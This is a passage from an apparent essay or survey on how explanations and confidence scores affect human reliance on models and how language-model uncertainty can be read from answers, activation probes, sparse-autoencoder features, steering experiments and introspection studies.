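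*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports an even smaller study, with five medical experts. They saw uncertainty scores alongside a model's classifications of blood cells and still agreed with 12 of 30 wrong ones. But some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who trusted the scores would have accepted them.

### From effects on people to claims about models

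The level of a confidence score changed people's behaviour more consistently than explanations did. But Zhang and colleagues' explanation, a bar chart, also contained the model's confidence. The bars added up to the model's overall score, so in principle anyone could work out the confidence from them. If the bars are in log-odds, as is common, and those for a high income exceed those against by 0.1, the model gives a high income a probability of about 0.52. If they exceed them by 3, the probability is 0.95. Participants didn't seem to work this out, so the difference in behaviour doesn't show that scores and explanations carry different information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people looked at whether the biggest bars made sense, and marital status looks like a sensible reason whether the model is confident or not.

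Explanations and confidence scores can affect people differently because they give different information or because they present the same information differently. Different effects therefore don't by themselves refute the claim that interpretability and uncertainty quantification are one idea, and similar effects wouldn't confirm it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, reasoning and confidence scores both made people more likely to accept a wrong verdict, but people couldn't learn from a score of "65%" which web page the model had relied on.

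Almost all of these experiments also used post hoc explanations or text from a language model, whereas the one-idea claim is about ante hoc interpretability. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier studies, including some with directly interpretable models, that found that transparency had little effect on people's willingness to trust a model. If a loan officer ignores a short decision tree, that is evidence about how loan officers use models, but it doesn't make the tree less transparent.

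If explanations and uncertainty estimates complement each other, people should catch more mistakes with both. The experiments are better evidence on this, and so far they offer little support. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people accept more of a model's recommendations without improving performance beyond what confidence scores achieved alone. Warren and colleagues found no change in reliance when they added explanations to a certainty score. But most participants had little information that was unavailable to the model. A fair test would need participants who do have such information, like the analyst in Tomsett and colleagues' scenario who caught a mistake by knowing about enemy camouflage.

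### A correct picture of the model's limits

A defender of a close link could reply that explanations and confidence scores serve the same purpose, which is to help people understand where a model fails. Zhang and colleagues call this understanding a mental model of the system's "error boundaries". A loan officer who keeps seeing low confidence for self-employed applicants may conclude that the model is weak there. Another officer might reach the same conclusion from explanations that never mention employment type. Both could then recognise a doubtful case without seeing a score or an explanation.

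Few of these experiments test this, because most measure decisions while the display is still on the screen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour, not how people understood the model. A direct test would train one group with confidence scores and another with explanations, remove both displays, and ask everyone to predict which new cases the model will get wrong. If both groups improved equally and on the same cases, that would be good evidence that explanations and confidence scores serve the same purpose, though it wouldn't show that they are the same thing.

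A confidence score can also be useful without helping anyone understand the model. Jain and colleagues let the fact-checking model judge every sentence on which its confidence was above 62 per cent and sent the rest to people, who never needed to see the score. The model alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time and a majority vote of people 80.6 per cent, but the combination was right 89.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when the people could also read the model's search results and quotations.

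## Reading a language model's uncertainty from its internal states

A system can sort its own cases by confidence even if nobody can follow how it works. Large language models are the leading example. They calculate their answers from billions of learned numbers, too many for a person to read, yet researchers have found signs of uncertainty inside them. If these signs are good enough, they count against Sokol and colleagues' claim that ante hoc interpretability is necessary for a strong notion of uncertainty quantification. But researchers find these signs by studying a model's internal workings, so the results may also be a success for interpretability.

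A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token in the text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. It then uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can estimate how uncertain an answer is by asking the model, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or examining the activations.

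### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to gauge a language model's uncertainty is to ask it for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-following models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

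Larger models can do better. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answers had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.75. But most commercial systems don't disclose token probabilities, so users often have only the stated confidence.

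### Comparing several answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, at most a few of its answers can be right. Counting different answers is harder than it sounds, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning first. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the usual procedure. They draw ten answers to a question, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

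H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are all worded differently, but six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Grouping them by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits. Without grouping, each answer would count as different and the entropy would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. It would still be 3.32 bits if all ten answers meant Canberra, whereas the semantic entropy would be 0.

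Ten answers that all mean Sydney would also give a semantic entropy of 0, so the measure misses mistakes that the model makes consistently, just as the entropy split misses mistakes that every member of an ensemble shares. Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. "Name a city in Australia" has many correct answers, and giving a different one each time doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

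Semantic entropy uses only the model's answers, so calculating it requires no understanding of how the model works. Its main practical drawback is that answering each question takes five to ten times as much computation.

### Training a probe on activations

Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid this cost by predicting semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. They used a probe (a small classifier) in the form of a logistic regression:

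probability of high semantic entropy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. To train the probe, they recorded h for many questions, drew ten answers to each, and labelled each question as having high or low semantic entropy. They didn't need to know which answers were right.

They tested probes on five models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and four collections of questions. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC that rose to between 0.7 and 0.95 in later layers. The probes did nearly as well with activations from the end of the question, before the model began to answer.

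High scores like these can come from shortcuts. On a collection of biomedical questions, one model's probe did very well even in the earliest layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and therefore low entropy. In a further test to rule out such shortcuts, they paired each trivia question with a passage that contained its answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 on their scale. The probe's predictions of entropy also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

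The probe has the same form as the bank's logistic regression, but its inputs are thousands of activations that may individually mean nothing to a person. Sokol and Vogt consider linear models with such inputs hard to interpret. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about uncertainty, but it doesn't show how the model computes that information or whether the model uses it.

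### Probes on new topics

Many researchers train probes to predict directly whether an answer is right. Kossen and colleagues compared these accuracy probes with their semantic entropy probes on datasets left out of training. The semantic entropy probes were better at detecting wrong answers by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and the length of the answers, but they did worse than methods that draw ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. An accuracy probe may instead learn which subjects a model is good at, which doesn't help with new subjects.

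Results from 2026 fit this suspicion, though they vary a good deal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained accuracy probes on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes' AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.66 on science and common-sense questions and on factual claims. New probes trained on each of those collections worked there, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but the direction a probe learned from one collection was wrong for another. Training on several collections at once raised performance on the science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 percentage points for three of the models.

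Other probes' scores drop less on new collections of questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), the best probe for a small Gemma model scored 0.81 on the trivia questions it was trained on, 0.74 on one new collection and 0.65 on another, which asks about obscure people and things. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy of the model's provisional predictions at each layer instead of the raw activations. Its average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on new collections, where two other methods averaged 0.74 and 0.68. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on school mathematics problems worked about as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them, but this shows transfer only within mathematics.

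How well a probe works on new collections of questions also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat a guesser who always picks the more common outcome. On new collections, probes for a Llama model kept 81 per cent of this advantage, which fell from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the guesser on average. A user can't tell from a probe's score alone whether the probe has kept its advantage, so it needs testing on each new kind of question.

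### Whose uncertainty a probe detects

A probe that predicts a model's mistakes might be recognising hard questions rather than the model's own uncertainty. If so, a different model's activations could often predict the same mistakes, because some questions are hard for all models. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict a model's mistakes from its own activations and others to predict the same mistakes from a different model's activations on the same question.

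Overall, the probes on other models did about as well as those on the model's own activations. One reason is that the models tended to fail on the same questions. They were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent, which grew in later layers. The researchers think this reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. On mathematical questions, there was still no advantage.

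*Grounding Probes* (2026) deliberately uses this to detect one model's errors from the activations of a second model that reads the text. After training on one collection, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The second model's activations can contain evidence about the first model's text, but not the first model's internal uncertainty.

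An accurate warning that a model is likely to be wrong may be enough for uncertainty quantification, whatever its source. DEUP, for example, relies on a second model. The source matters a great deal for interpretability, though, because if a probe can predict a model's errors equally well from another model's activations, its success isn't evidence that the first model represents its own uncertainty.

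### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

To find out what makes a model cautious, researchers have to find something inside it that leads to caution and check what happens when they change it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this for questions about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

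They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, although they aren't inputs like a borrower's income. Training an autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rewritten one and λ sets how much each extra feature costs. This resembles Rudin and colleagues' training objective, but here the penalty simplifies a description of the model and leaves the model as it was, so this is post hoc explanation.

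Ferrando and colleagues calculated the difference between how often each feature was active on known names and how often it was active on unknown ones. They then chose the features with the largest differences in each direction across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

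Next, they changed the activations directly, which is called steering. They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names of each type. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. They used randomly chosen features as a control.

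They also traced part of the route from feature to answer. Some components, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads give less weight to the name, even when it was famous. This describes a mechanism, because it identifies a cause, an intermediate step and an effect. But it may not precisely describe the model's ordinary behaviour, because the steering vectors were about twice as large as the activations they changed. The effects were also weaker in two larger models.

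Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a similar mechanism, in which declining to answer is the default. Features that promote declining are active whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Artificially activating the known-answer features makes the model name a sport for a person it has no information about. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features isn't enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan, so this account is incomplete.

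The mechanism also explains one kind of mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model names a famous one that he didn't write. His name is familiar enough to keep the model from declining to answer, but the model doesn't have the right answer. A probe might flag this answer as doubtful, but its score wouldn't show that the familiar name caused the mistake.

### From confidence to answering or declining

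Kumaran and colleagues used similar interventions to study where stated confidence comes from. Their evidence suggests that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence while answering and retrieves it later, rather than working it out only when asked. Information about confidence collects at the line break straight after the answer, before the request for a rating appears in the text. When they replaced the activations there with those from a question on which the model was less confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations at this point explained 38 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10 per cent for measures based on token probabilities.

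They also found places where a probe could detect confidence but steering had no effect, so information can be present in a model without contributing to its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction for stated confidence is at right angles to the one for calibration. Moving the activations along one direction doesn't change their position along the other, so a model can state more confidence with no change in the internal signal that tracks its accuracy.

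Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined how a model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it had to answer, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with an option to decline. An increase of 0.1 in confidence in the first round lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the questions' difficulty or topic. Stated confidence also helped to predict declining in all four models they tested, even though it was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers.

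To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activations on 25 high-confidence ones, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. The share of questions the model declined ranged from 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. The vectors were at most about 6 per cent as large as the activations, so this steering was much weaker than Ferrando and colleagues'.

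They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from the option to decline towards the real answers. This share is less informative than it looks because Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so the shift in probabilities is nearly the same thing as the decision it is meant to explain. They also built the vector partly from the model's probability of declining, so the vector may represent a tendency to decline as well as low confidence. The measurements made before there was an option to decline don't have this problem.

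Gemma's confidence affects whether it answers a question, but on the questions tested it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When steering made the model decline two-thirds of the questions, it got 59.2 per cent of the rest right, compared with 53.7 per cent when it answered almost everything. A probe on its activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

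### Introspection

Asking a model how uncertain it is would be a form of interpretability if its answers came from examining its internal states. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge of one's own states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person can feel directly but others have to infer from outward signs.

A correct self-report isn't enough to establish privileged access. The same paper discusses a language model that could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Song and others found that it generally reported a low temperature when asked to write a "factual" sentence. The model may have just associated factual writing with low temperatures, an association any reader of the sentence could make.

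*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspection. In experiments at Anthropic, Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models. The models could then sometimes report that something had changed, though they could not have inferred this from the words in the prompt.

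Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this isn't enough. A model might detect that its state is unusual without representing that someone altered it, just as a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often reported that someone had altered their activations in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude, so it may do better.

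They also re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels calculated from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words matched or outperformed the model. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

Some better evidence for privileged access comes from Binder and others, who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained on the same information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results "mixed", which seems right. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone often can't settle the question and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism.

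A model's stated confidence can be a good uncertainty estimate even if it doesn't come from introspection. For example, a model can be well calibrated if it infers from the wording of a question that it will probably be wrong. But its stated confidence would then be a prediction about its answer, as a probe's score is, and wouldn't explain how it reached the answer.

### Uncertainty estimates without transparency by design

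Semantic entropy and probes count as uncertainty quantification on the loose reading because they rank individual answers by reliability, and researchers can check the ranking. A probe could also meet the strict reading if it were further calibrated on questions with known answers. Neither method needs a model whose structure people can follow, so both are evidence against the claim that good uncertainty estimates require transparency by design.

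A defender of the claim could reply that a probe doesn't quantify uncertainty in a strong sense if it fails without warning on a new topic. That is a fair criticism of many probes, but transparent models can fail in the same way, as the bank's logistic regression does for the applicant on 400,000.

Research on mechanisms supports the more modest claim that understanding a model can improve its uncertainty estimates. Someone who knows that familiar names make a model less likely to decline to answer can test a probe on obscure questions about famous people, where the model is likely to be overconfident. But that understanding came from studying a finished model, so it is a benefit of post hoc explanation. It also covers only one reason for declining, in a few models, and doesn't provide a probability that any particular answer is wrong.

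These experiments can't show whether a transparent model would have better uncertainty estimates, because no short decision tree can answer trivia questions.
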